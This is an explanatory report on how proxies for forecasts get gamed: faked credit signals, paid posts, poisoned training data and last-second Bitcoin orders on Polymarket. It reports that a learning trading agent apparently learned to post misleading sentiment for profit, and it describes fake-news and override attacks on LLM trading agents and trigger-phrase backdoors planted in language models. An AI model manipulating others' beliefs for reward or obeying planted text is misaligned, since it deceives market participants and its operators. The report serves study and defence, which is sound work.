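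These calculations assume that the noise is independent of the goal. That is doubtful for mention counts, because a share that many people want to buy also attracts more jokes and reposts. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

*Extremal Goodhart* is an out-of-distribution failure that occurs because optimisation selects extreme values of the proxy. One possible cause is that the fitted rule is too simple. Suppose the true relation between mentions and returns bends slightly, taking 0.08 percentage points off the return at 400 mentions. A firm whose data end at 400 could not distinguish so small a bend from ordinary price movements. If the bend grows with the square of the count, it takes 12.5 points off at 5,000 mentions, and the firm loses 2.6% where the fitted line forecast a gain of 9.9%. The relation may also be of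 a different kind at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A firm that always buys the most-mentioned of 1,000 shares will encounter extreme counts more often than one that follows a single share.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a developer who uses a wind-speed model to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. In the share example, a company's managers might notice that the share price tends to rise after a burst of mentions. They might then mistake this symptom of interest in the share for its cause, and hold a prize draw for people who post the ticker. The number of mentions goes up, but the people who enter want the prize and have no plans to buy the share.

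*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another person with different aims, such as a shareholder who pays for posts. She can also exploit the rule without faking any mentions. If she knows that programs buy above 150 mentions, she can wait for a day when a joke pushes the count past 150 and sell to them. The firm then tends to buy when a well-informed owner wants to sell.

To deal with the shareholder, the firm has to work out what she knows, what she wants and what her options cost. It can also discount noisy counts and refuse to trade outside the range of its training data, but those precautions won't stop her.

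### A threshold that people can reach by faking

In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues described this kind of problem as a game, which they called *strategic classification*. The designer of a scoring rule first announces the rule. Each person then chooses which signals to present, weighing the value of a better decision against the effort or money needed to change the signals. The designer tries to find the rule that will be most accurate after people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the research that followed.

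Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and those with a real score of 70 or more are good risks. The bank sets its threshold at 70. A loan is worth 2 to an applicant, and each point of score costs 0.5 to fake, so applicants will fake up to 4 points to reach the threshold. (An applicant who needs exactly 4 points breaks even; assume that she fakes them too.) Applicants with real scores from 66 to 70 all present a score of 70 and get loans. The bank may notice that nobody scores between 66 and 70 and that unusually many people score exactly 70, but it can't tell which of them faked.

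If the bank raises the threshold to 74, only applicants with real scores of 70 or more can reach it, so the bank again accepts all the good risks and nobody else. But good risks with real scores below 74 now have to fake too. An applicant with a real score of 71 must spend 1.5 to get a loan worth 2, although she would have qualified for free if nobody faked. Podimata reports that Milli and colleagues proved a general trade-off of this kind between the designer's accuracy and the welfare of the people scored.

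Raising the threshold restores perfect accuracy only because faking costs everyone the same. The table shows what happens when it doesn't.

| Cost of faking one point | Most points a person will fake | Lowest real score accepted, threshold 70 | Threshold 74 | Threshold 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 66 | 70 | 74 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 68 | 72 | 76 |

No threshold is right for all three groups. At a threshold of 74, the bank lends to some bad risks who can easily fake a higher score and rejects some good risks who can't. If faking is easier for people with money, time or technical knowledge, the errors favour people who already have an advantage. Podimata describes the same pattern in a model by Hu and colleagues, in which the designer's best rule wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged one. Subsidising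 the disadvantaged group's costs of faking can leave everyone worse off.

Differences between people also explain how faking makes scores less informative. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) consider rules that reward every extra point rather than using a threshold. If everyone finds faking equally easy, all scores rise by the same amount and the designer can subtract the increase. People waste effort, but the scores predict as well as before. If some people find faking easier than others, a high score may belong to either a good borrower or a skilled faker.

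Most of the theory assumes that the designer knows what it costs people to fake a signal, but a real bank doesn't know this. Podimata cites a proof by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld that a designer who relies on a single assumed cost has no useful guarantee of accuracy unless that cost is exactly right. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the rule that does best in the worst case over a range of possible costs. A rough estimate can still help a lot in a particular case. Björkegren and colleagues chose a simulation to show how badly ordinary methods can fail. In it, the squared error of a standard regression rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people adapted. A rule that allowed for the true costs had an error of 1.9. When the assumed costs were double the true ones and ignored interactions between signals, the error was 10.8.

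### Faking a signal and improving what it measures

In the bank example, an applicant's real score never changes. In practice, some ways of raising a score also make a person a better risk. Podimata contrasts paying off debts, which makes a borrower more creditworthy, with opening extra credit cards, which only makes the borrower look more creditworthy.

Suppose applicants can also raise their real score, at a cost of 0.8 per point. Faking costs only 0.5 per point, so they fake. If the bank starts checking documents and this raises the cost of faking to 1 per point, real improvement becomes cheaper. Since 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, applicants below 70 whose real scores are at least 67.5 will raise them to 70. With the threshold at 70, the bank then lends only to good risks, and there are more of them than before.

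A threshold of 74 would now be a mistake. Nobody will raise their score by more than 2.5 points, so the bank would reject good risks with scores between 70 and 71.5. A higher threshold helps when people fake and can do harm when they improve, so the bank needs to know which they are doing.

Past data often cannot show whether changing a signal would change the outcome. Borrowers with more phone contacts may repay more often, but that doesn't show what happens when a borrower adds contacts to get a loan. Podimata reports that Miller and colleagues showed that designing a rule that rewards improvement and discourages faking amounts to discovering which signals cause the outcome. People's adaptation to a rule can provide evidence of this. If many applicants add contacts and their repayment rate stays the same, the contacts were not a cause of repayment. Bechavod and colleagues proved that in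 some linear models, a designer who keeps retraining on such responses eventually recovers the true causal weights.

### Phone scores in Kenya

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base credit scores on how they use their phones. By one 2018 estimate, 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recount a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. Their field experiment in Nairobi measured how much people change their phone use for money and tested whether a scoring rule can account for those changes. They believe it was the first experiment to deploy such a rule and test it against real manipulation.

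The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other phone use. Regulations prevented the team from making loans, so the app paid small rewards instead. In some weeks participants did not have to change anything. In others the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final stage the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners based on their phone use.

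The single-behaviour weeks revealed what each behaviour costs to change. The researchers assumed that each extra action is harder than the one before, so that d extra actions cost ½ × c × d², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. A participant who earns r for each action does best with

d = r / c.

The table applies this formula to some of the estimated costs.

| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents) | Extra actions a week for 1 cent each |
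|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Making a call that goes unanswered | 1.91 | 0.5 |

Texts are cheap, and a participant can send them without anyone's help. However, a direct estimate of 24.5 extra texts for each cent offered is imprecise, with a standard error of 16. People also differed in skill. Those in the top tenth found it at least twice as easy to change their phone use as those in the bottom tenth did.

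The researchers then built two kinds of rule from the same data, each using at most three signals. The ordinary rule, fitted with a standard method called LASSO, assumed that people would go on using their phones as before. The robust rule minimised the average of

[target − a − b × (usual behaviour + b / c)]²,

where b is the weight on a signal. The b / c term is the change in behaviour that the rule itself will cause, so the fitting process avoids putting large weights on signals that are easy to fake. In the rule for predicting income, high earners sent fewer texts and made more calls. The robust version cut the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls made by only 13%.

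Participants were randomly assigned one of the rules. Some saw their rule's exact terms and a calculator for their earnings, while others learned only which characteristic the app was predicting. The next table gives the typical payment error across all the predicted characteristics.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
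| In use, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to adapt, and clearly better once participants knew the terms. Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule's, so allowing for manipulation removed about 59% of the increase in error from disclosure (standard error 19 percentage points).

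This is good evidence that a designer can measure how hard signals are to fake and use that measurement, but the setting was easy in some respects. Only a few dollars were at stake, and no participant had months to study a rule. The signals were also weak to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the differences in income. The researchers' model greatly overestimated how much disclosure would harm the ordinary rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the observed error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer, at $4.02 compared with an observed $4.13.

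Running such an experiment is expensive, so the team also asked people how they would respond to payments, but the answers were a poor substitute. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the answers implied that making a call was about 1.4 times as costly as sending a text, while the experiment implied a ratio of about 14. The model predicted that a rule based on the survey would still have achieved roughly four fifths of the robust rule's advantage when guessing income, but none of it when guessing intelligence.

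### Secret and public scoring rules

Secrecy worked fairly well in Kenya because participants were bad at guessing the rule. When they did not know it, only 38.5% of the measured changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. Some who wanted to look like high earners sent more texts, which lowered their payment.

Secrecy may not protect lenders for long. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had no access to the lender's formula and worked it out by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a secret rule can seem to work well, then fail suddenly when someone discovers how to exploit it. Lenders usually respond by retraining their models, but this cycle may never settle, and they learn only from losses they have already made. The law can also limit secrecy. The European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information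 about the logic" of automated decisions.

Secrecy can also make a rule less accurate. Suppose the bank sets its threshold at 74 because it expects applicants to fake four points, but keeps the figure secret. An applicant with a real score of 71 who believes the threshold is 70 will not fake, and the bank will reject a good risk. If only some applicants know the threshold, no setting works, because the bank will accept informed bad risks at 70 and reject uninformed good ones at 74. Podimata reports that Ghalme and colleagues studied the difference in error between secret and disclosed rules, which they call the "price of opacity", and found that either kind of rule can be more accurate. Disclosure lets the designer predict how people will respond.

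Keeping a scoring rule partly secret tends to favour people with knowledgeable friends. In a model by Bechavod and colleagues that Podimata describes, people infer the rule from the experience of others in their own group. Some groups can end up with lower real quality as a result, even when the designer tries to maximise everyone's welfare.

A designer can also choose how much to reveal. Cohen and colleagues show how to release enough information for qualified applicants to pass but too little for unqualified ones to fake their way in. Braverman and Garg find that the most accurate rule may have to include some randomness, though a bank could have legal trouble explaining why it treated identical applicants differently. These results are theoretical, and Podimata's main complaint is that the field has yet to find a concrete application in which anyone can deploy its methods and compare them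 with other robust ones. The Kenyan experiment is a start, but it tested only simple linear rules with modest rewards.

The Kenyan results suggest that a lender who must explain its rule, or whose rule is likely to leak, would do better to measure how hard faking is and design the rule to work even when applicants know it. A trading firm doesn't owe applicants an explanation, so it can keep its formula secret. But someone who wants to push up a share price doesn't need the formula if they know that some programs buy when mentions rise.

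## Fake posts and poisoned training data

Someone who knows that trading programs buy a share when mentions of it rise can pay for 300 posts that mention it. Their effect depends on who or what reads them. A trading firm's program may count the posts that night and place an order. The firm may also train the next version of its model on them. Other forum users may believe the posts, buy the share and write posts of their own, which the program also counts.

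To mislead a model in use, an attacker only has to publish something the model will read, though knowing how the model works helps a lot. To corrupt the model's training, which researchers call *data poisoning*, the attacker has to get material into the archive and keep it there until the next retraining, which may be months away. Misleading people requires no knowledge of any model, but the attacker needs an audience that trusts them. This is also the hardest of the three for the firm to undo. If 20 fake posts persuade 200 forum users to post, deleting the 20 leaves 200 posts by real people.

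### Changing one word in a tweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, tested how easily a single tweet could mislead models that forecast share prices. The three models, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, were neural networks that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. The data covered 88 shares from 2014 to 2016, excluding days when a share's price barely moved.

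The researchers assumed that an attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, so they left the real ones in place and added a fake one. The fake tweet copied a real one but replaced one word with a near-synonym, a change that most readers would overlook. Two search methods used the model's calculations to choose the tweet and the word. The table shows how many of the model's correct predictions became wrong.

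| Model | Random change | First search method | Second search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Adding more tweets or changing more words made the attack only slightly more effective. In simulated trading on Stocknet's forecasts over about two years, an investor who started with $10,000 ended with about $7,500 without the attack and about $4,300 with it.

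The success rates overstate what a real attacker could do, because the researchers attacked only correct predictions, and nobody knows in advance which predictions will be correct. Xie and colleagues thought such models could be right about 60% of the time at best. If an attacker reversed 16.8% of all predictions from a model that accurate, some wrong predictions would become right, so accuracy would fall only to 56.6%. An attacker using the search methods would also need access to the model's inner workings, which a trading firm would keep secret. Xie told Laws (2022), who reported on the work for the University of Illinois, that attackers could not see the results of their attack. His co-author Dakuo Wang thought the real danger was an investment company attacking its competitors' models.

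### Language models that trade on news

Some newer trading programs give news to a language model, which then decides whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple agent of this kind on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it prices and news for 15 American shares. Adding a made-up news item changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs without one. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions, a common concern in language-model security, worked only 14% of the time. The agent was instructed to trade on news, so a false report could change its decision without overriding those instructions.

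The agent had no way to check whether a report was true. Rewording a report without changing its claim could cut the success rate from 100% to zero, so the agent was responding largely to style. But news about other companies changed its decision only 7% of the time.

Stronger models were still often fooled. Five of the most effective fakes succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against the larger GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. GPT-5 resisted dramatic false claims better than GPT-4o but was worse at ignoring invented price indicators. Tests that label their fakes can make a model look much safer than it is. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when a label marked the fake as adversarial, but it did so 46% of the time when the same text appeared as an ordinary headline.

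A changed decision doesn't always lose money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices with $10,000 in the agent's account and another $10,000 in borrowed money. A single fake item changed the final balance by $125 or less on average. A long run of false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one share rose sharply. The attacker controlled the direction of about $16,000 of orders, which would hardly affect a large company's share price. But if 1,000 customers ran similar agents on the same news feed, one post could direct $16 million of orders within seconds. That estimate simply multiplies one agent's orders by 1,000, and real customers' agents would differ more than identical copies do.

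*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs of trading agent over one simulated month, without trading costs. An agent that chose its own tools and steps gained 7.81% with no news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when the researchers mixed in fabricated stories, so fake news was worse for it than no news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps gained 5.83% despite the fake news, with much smaller swings. However, it kept only 27% of its money in shares on average, compared with 69% for the first agent. It may have been safer because it invested less, and Yan and colleagues also doubt that it was better at resisting false stories.

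### A trading agent that learned to post

The researchers in those experiments tried to mislead a model. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) asked whether a trading program might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

Byrd's agent learned by trial and error on a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders. About every 30 seconds it chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, and the second set the mood, from −1 to 1, of a post that a language model wrote about the stock. A second program, the sentiment trader, read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. The learning agent's only reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what either number meant.

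The agent's average profit per trial was $533 when both programs could trade but the agent could not post. When it could post, the average was $803, about 50% more, and profits rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to choose the tone of its posts so that the sentiment trader's orders would move prices in the agent's favour.

The profits are weaker evidence for this than the 50% suggests. Results varied widely from trial to trial. If the trials are treated as independent, the $270 gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so luck could easily have produced it. The sentiment trader's average loss grew only from $17.30 to $19.75, so almost all of the extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, which could not adapt to the agent's actions. Byrd also tested the agent on the same hour of trading it had learned from.

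A simulation like this can show that rewarding a program for profit gives it an incentive to mislead if it is able to post, even if nobody asks it to. It cannot show how much a real program would gain, because the simulated sentiment trader followed a fixed rule and kept trading on the feed however much it lost, whereas a real trader might stop reading it. Byrd suggests replacing the sentiment trader with one that also learns, to find out how much manipulation it takes before the trader ignores the posts.

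### Bots and pump-and-dump schemes

In a *pump and dump*, someone buys cheap shares, spreads false claims to raise their price, and sells them to people who believed the claims. In December 2022, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged eight social-media personalities over an alleged $100 million pump and dump on Twitter and the chat service Discord.

Prosecutions are a poor guide to how common such schemes are. *Detecting Pump&Dump Stock Market Manipulation from Online Forums* (Nam and Skillicorn, 2023) cites a count of manipulation cases that Taiwan prosecuted between 1991 and 2010. Only 3.39% relied on false information, and the rest relied on deceptive trades. False information may be rarer or just harder to prove, and most of those years came before large social networks.

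Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, looked for organised promotion in about 9 million tweets about American shares from May to September 2017. They counted hourly tweets about each of 6,689 shares and found 1,926 bursts, in which the count was more than ten standard deviations above the share's average. Retweets made up 60% of the tweets in a typical burst, compared with 23% overall. Many of these tweets tagged a few large companies alongside many tiny ones, whose shares were often traded outside the main exchanges. Companies tagged together mostly had no industry in common and differed more in size than randomly chosen groups. Cresci and colleagues think the aim was to promote the tiny companies to people who followed the large ones.

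A detection program classified 71% of the accounts behind the suspicious tweets as bots, and Twitter suspended 37% within a few months. This is good evidence of organised promotion, but tweet counts cannot show whether anyone bought the shares. Even if nobody did, the tweets distort the data of firms that count mentions, because a bot that tags Apple to promote a tiny company also adds a mention to Apple's total.

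Cresci and colleagues also describe the rise of Cynk Technology, an unknown company that was briefly worth $6 billion in 2014. They say trading programs bought its shares because the programs had detected a fake discussion about the company. This explanation rests on a press report, and price records alone could not confirm it.

### How much poison a model needs

One day of fake posts can do lasting damage to a simple model. Suppose the firm's 250 training days average 150 mentions, with a standard deviation of 80. Bots then raise one day's count to 5,000, and an average return follows. Least-squares fitting gives far more weight to days with extreme counts. Adding this one day therefore cuts the slope b from 0.002% to about 0.00013%, so the model almost stops responding to mentions. If the firm had capped each day's count at 400, the slope would have fallen only to 0.0019%.

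Less extreme fakes have a smaller effect when there is more real data. Suppose 50 real busy days were followed by an average gain of 0.3%, and someone fakes ten more busy days followed by no gain. The average falls to 0.25%. With 500 real busy days, it would fall only to 0.294%. By this reasoning, a large language model should be very hard to poison, because it learns from an enormous amount of text.

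Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this reasoning can fail. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 crafted documents into the training text to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish.

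The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

A likely reason is that more clean text won't change the model's response to a trigger phrase that appears only in the poisoned documents. For a claim about a well-known share, though, the training data will also include plenty of honest text about that company. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model recommend a share.

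Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training. They also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and another, added later during fine-tuning, that made a model comply with harmful requests. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, which the researchers assumed was possible.

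A trading firm that scores posts with someone else's language model is exposed to any backdoor in that model. Checking the scores on ordinary posts would not reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally until a post contains the trigger.

### Detecting fake posts when they are rare

Nam and Skillicorn trained programs to recognise pump-and-dump posts by their wording. They collected 18,555 posts between October 2019 and June 2020 from two Reddit forums about penny stocks (shares that trade for less than $5). They had no list of proven frauds, so they labelled the posts from market data. A post counted as part of a scheme if the share's price and trading volume both rose unusually far above their average for the previous five days and the price then dropped. They left out the steepest rises, which they thought more likely to reflect real news. They labelled 3,006 posts, or 16%,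 as part of a scheme. Their preferred program was a neural network that also learned from comments.

| | Labelled as a scheme | Not labelled as a scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 2,304 | 2,068 |
| No alarm | 702 | 13,481 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the program classified correctly, (2,304 + 13,481) / 18,555, or 85%. That sounds good, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 84% of the time. The F1 score leaves out the 13,481 posts that the program correctly ignored:

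F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + missed cases).

This gives 4,608 / 7,378, or 62%. A program that never raised an alarm would score zero. The network caught 77% of the labelled posts, but only 53% of its alarms were correct.

The program's alarms would be much less reliable where schemes are rarer. The next table assumes that the program still catches 77% of schemes and raises a false alarm on 13.3% of other posts.

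| Share of posts that belong to a scheme | Schemes caught per 10,000 posts | False alarms per 10,000 posts | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 1,242 | 1,115 | 53% |
| 1% | 77 | 1,317 | 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,329 | 0.6% |

Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. If nobody believes a fraudulent post, the price doesn't move and the post is labeled innocent. Honest excitement can also raise a price for a few days. Many posts were so short that their wording provided little evidence, and nearly interchangeable predictions that a price would rise received opposite labels.

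A regulator cannot investigate 1,300 genuine posts to find 77 fake ones. A trading firm can tolerate false alarms more easily, because it accuses nobody and loses only some genuine posts. Its problem is the fake posts that the filter misses. On a day with 100 genuine posts and 300 paid ones, a filter with these error rates would remove about 13 genuine posts and 230 paid ones, leaving about 157. If the firm buys whenever the count is above 150, it would still buy.

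Other detectors compare posts with one another. *AIMM* (Neela, 2025) measures what share of all pairs of posts about a company are nearly identical. If the 300 paid posts were copies of one text, they would form 56% of the day's pairs, which would be easy to notice. But if a language model wrote each one differently, the measure could stay near zero. Byrd generated about 650,000 posts with small models running on local machines, so varying the text is no longer expensive.

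AIMM combines this measure with the number of posts, their tone, signs of bots, and unusual prices or trading volume to produce a risk score. Neela reports that the score flagged GameStop 22 days before its peak in January 2021. This is very weak evidence because the test set had only three positive cases and the social-media data was artificial. Reddit's records for 2021 were unavailable, so Neela generated data to match published descriptions of such episodes.

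### Limiting the influence of fake posts

The firm can also reduce the effect of fake posts without identifying them, for example by counting each account only once a day or by giving new accounts a tenth of the usual weight. The table shows the mention count on a day with 300 paid posts and 100 genuine ones, if each genuine post comes from a different, established account.

| Counting rule | Paid posts from 10 new accounts | From 300 new accounts | From 300 old accounts |
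|---|---|---|---|
| Count every post | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| One mention per account | 110 | 400 | 400 |
| New accounts count one tenth | 130 | 130 | 400 |
| Both limits | 101 | 130 | 400 |

The limits keep the count below 150 unless the attacker has many old accounts, so they make an attack harder but still possible. They also hide some real interest. One of the forums that Nam and Skillicorn studied grew from 139,000 to 257,000 members in nine months, and the firm wants to detect such waves of new investors. Even a trusted source can carry a false report, as the Associated Press's account did after it was hacked in 2013.

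Limits on volume do little to protect a model that reads the news, because one fake item can be enough to mislead it. Wang and Saxena surrounded a fake report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still succeeded every time. Those headlines were general market news, so the test doesn't show what would happen if genuine reports contradicted the fake. Waiting for an independent source to confirm a report should help, but the firm would trade later than its rivals.

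Dividing the work among several models had mixed results. Fakes changed the decision 9% of the time when separate analyst models reported to one trading model, but 74% of the time when the models debated one another. The analysts all read the same news feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The firm has more time to protect its training data than its daily trades. Nam and Skillicorn cite research that found the selling in a pump and dump typically happens within four days. A firm that retrains every three months could wait a week before adding a busy day to its training data, and leave that day out if the price had risen and collapsed. This would also remove some genuine booms that collapsed, and a model trained without them would underestimate how often a rise reverses.

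Comparing posts with trading can also expose a fake surge. If mentions quadruple while trading volume stays normal, the posts probably don't reflect a rush to buy. This check works best when only programs have read the posts and none has acted on them. Once people believe a false claim, much of the enthusiasm becomes real, and volume and price rise along with mentions. If the firm's own program has started buying, its orders make the fake posts look even more credible.

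## Interfering with the outcome that settles a forecast

Someone with a financial stake in a forecast may tamper with the official figure that later decides whether the forecast was right, instead of corrupting the model's signals with, for example, paid fake posts. Prediction markets offer the clearest cases, because their rules specify that figure in advance and, on some platforms, anyone can look up which accounts won.

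### How a bet becomes a probability

A prediction market sells contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price in cents can be read as the percentage chance of the event. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 30% chance. She expects to collect 30 cents on average, so she buys. Purchases like hers push the price up until traders see no more profit in buying.

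*Settlement* is the procedure that fixes the official outcome. The rules usually name a source, such as a weather station or a price feed. The price is therefore, strictly, an estimate of the chance that the source will report the event, which is nearly the same as the chance of the event itself as long as nobody interferes with the source.

### Why manipulating a price can make it more accurate

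Economists have mostly not worried about attempts to distort these prices. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and a supporter buys contracts until the price reaches 70 cents, to make the candidate look strong. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell contracts worth 60 cents for 70, and expects to gain 10 cents on each one at the supporter's expense. The more the supporter spends, the more others can profit by commissioning polls and trading on the results.

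In a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, a manipulator's orders raise the rewards for informed trading and can make the price more accurate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarises the evidence for this argument. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran in 2006, the other traders expected biased orders and discounted them, so the orders did not reduce accuracy. Rhode and Strumpf (2008) studied attempts to manipulate real markets and found that prices soon returned to their earlier level.

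The argument assumes that traders can't change the event they are betting on. If the supporter could falsify the vote count, the people who sold at 70 cents would lose their money however good their polls were, and would have less reason to correct the price next time. A forecast of a bank run can also affect whether the run happens, but it can do so without anyone intending it, whereas the supporter would be trying to win the bet.

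### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Polymarket, a betting platform that records its trades on a public blockchain, lists a contract that traders can settle in their own favour. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as at the start, and a new one begins every five minutes. Until August 2026, Polymarket took each official start and end price from a single reading by Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

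Suppose a trader holds 10,000 "up" contracts, and Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left. She buys $1 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and sells it after the contracts settle. If the price falls back before she sells, she might lose 0.03%, or $300. Her contracts pay $10,000 if she wins, so the purchase is worthwhile if it raises her chance of winning by more than three percentage points. The trader's numbers are invented, but small moves often matter in this market because Bitcoin's typical change over five minutes was only 0.066%.

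Other traders can profit by selling Bitcoin to her at the inflated price, just as Hanson and Oprea's informed traders would. But most of their correction may come after the contract has settled, too late to affect the bet.

Dai and colleagues used the contract's launch on 12 February 2026 as a natural experiment. They divided each five-minute cycle into ten-second intervals and measured net order flow on Binance, the difference between buying and selling by traders who accept the prices on offer. They then compared the 56 days after the launch with 100 days in 2025, before Polymarket offered any such short Bitcoin contracts. After the launch, the size of net order flow in the final ten seconds, whether net buying or net selling, was about 50% higher relative to the earlier part of each cycle. Price changes in those seconds were 15% larger.

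About a tenth of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, which had not happened in 2025. This is evidence against traders responding to late news, because a price move caused by real news should last. The effects were also largest when a late order could decide the bet. In the 6% of cycles where the contract still cost 40 to 60 cents just before the close, order flow rose about 3.9 times as much as in other cycles, and a quarter of the price move reversed.

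### Bets that late orders overturned

Dai and colleagues next looked for the cycles most likely to contain a deliberate push. They divided the net order flow in each cycle's last ten seconds by the typical flow in that cycle, and classed the top tenth as manipulated. Each of these 1,613 cycles ended with a burst at least 16 times the typical flow. The table covers bursts that went against the side the market favoured.

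| Price of the favoured side ten seconds before the close | Other side won, manipulated cycles | Other side won, normal cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70 cents | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80 cents | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90 cents | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100 cents | 34% | 1% |

The last row includes 304 manipulated cycles. The market had treated the favoured side as almost certain to win, but that side lost about 104 times.

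The table is good evidence that late orders decided bets, but it doesn't show why people placed those orders, because a large purchase of Bitcoin makes "up" more likely to win whatever the buyer's reason. The cutoff also always counts a tenth of cycles as manipulated, whether the true share is 2% or 20%. The stronger evidence of intent is that the bursts grew when the contract appeared and were largest when the bet was close.

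Dai and colleagues estimate that 821 accounts gained $8.2 million before fees in the manipulated cycles. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and *market makers*, who constantly offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. The 821 accounts roughly broke even in all other cycles.

Those accounts are suspects because of their profits. The study labelled an account a manipulator if it had traded in at least five manipulated cycles and made at least $2,000 on them overall. With about 243,000 accounts in the market, a few would pass that test by luck, and they would also tend to break even elsewhere. The blockchain records what each account bet but not who placed the orders on Binance. The $8.2 million also excludes any losses the manipulators made on their Bitcoin trades.

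### Could the late orders be hedging?

The main innocent explanation is *hedging*, which means taking a second position to offset the risk of the first. A market maker that has sold "up" contracts loses if Bitcoin rises, and can protect itself by buying Bitcoin.

Dai and colleagues argue that hedging cannot explain the late trading in bets that were nearly decided. When one side costs more than 90 cents, a small change in Bitcoin's price normally has little effect on the contract's value, so a market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet late bursts of trading overturned a third of those bets. The timing does not fit hedging either. Market makers' exposure built up steadily through the cycle, but cumulative order flow on Binance was still close to zero after 215 of the 300 seconds, and about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten.

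The argument is weaker for bets that were still close. In its last seconds, a contract near even odds becomes very sensitive to Bitcoin's price, so some market makers may have had good reason to trade then. Dai and colleagues conclude only that hedging cannot explain the whole pattern.

### Longer contracts and averaged prices

A longer contract gives Bitcoin's price more time to move away from its starting point, beyond the reach of a late push. In Dai and colleagues' model, each order is a purchase or a sale, and a push can change the result only if the two have nearly cancelled out. Let π be the chance that an order comes from someone who knows Bitcoin's true value. For an even number of orders n, the chance that purchases and sales exactly cancel is

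(number of ways to choose n/2 orders from n) × ((1 − π²) / 4)^(n/2).

With π = 0.2, the chance is 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 8% after 30. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits this prediction. It raised order flow in the final ten seconds by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and did not detectably affect the price.

The other remedy is to settle on an average price. On 7 August 2026 Polymarket replaced the single readings with an average over 30 seconds, which it extended to 60 seconds a week later. For a push that lasts until the close,

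change in settlement price = size of push × seconds it lasts / 60.

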